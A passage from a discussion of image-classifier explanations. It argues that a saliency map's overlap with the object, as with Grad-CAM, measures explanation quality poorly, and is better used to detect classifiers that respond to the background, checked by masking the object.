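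A map's overlap with the object is also a poor measure of what people find acceptable. Kim and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between participants' confidence in the predictions and three measures of how well Grad-CAM's maps located the object.

Overlap with an object's outline would be more useful for describing the classifier than for grading the explanation. If the sets from several tools all fall outside the outline of the same object, the classifier is most likely responding to the background. We can check this by masking the object and running the classifier again.
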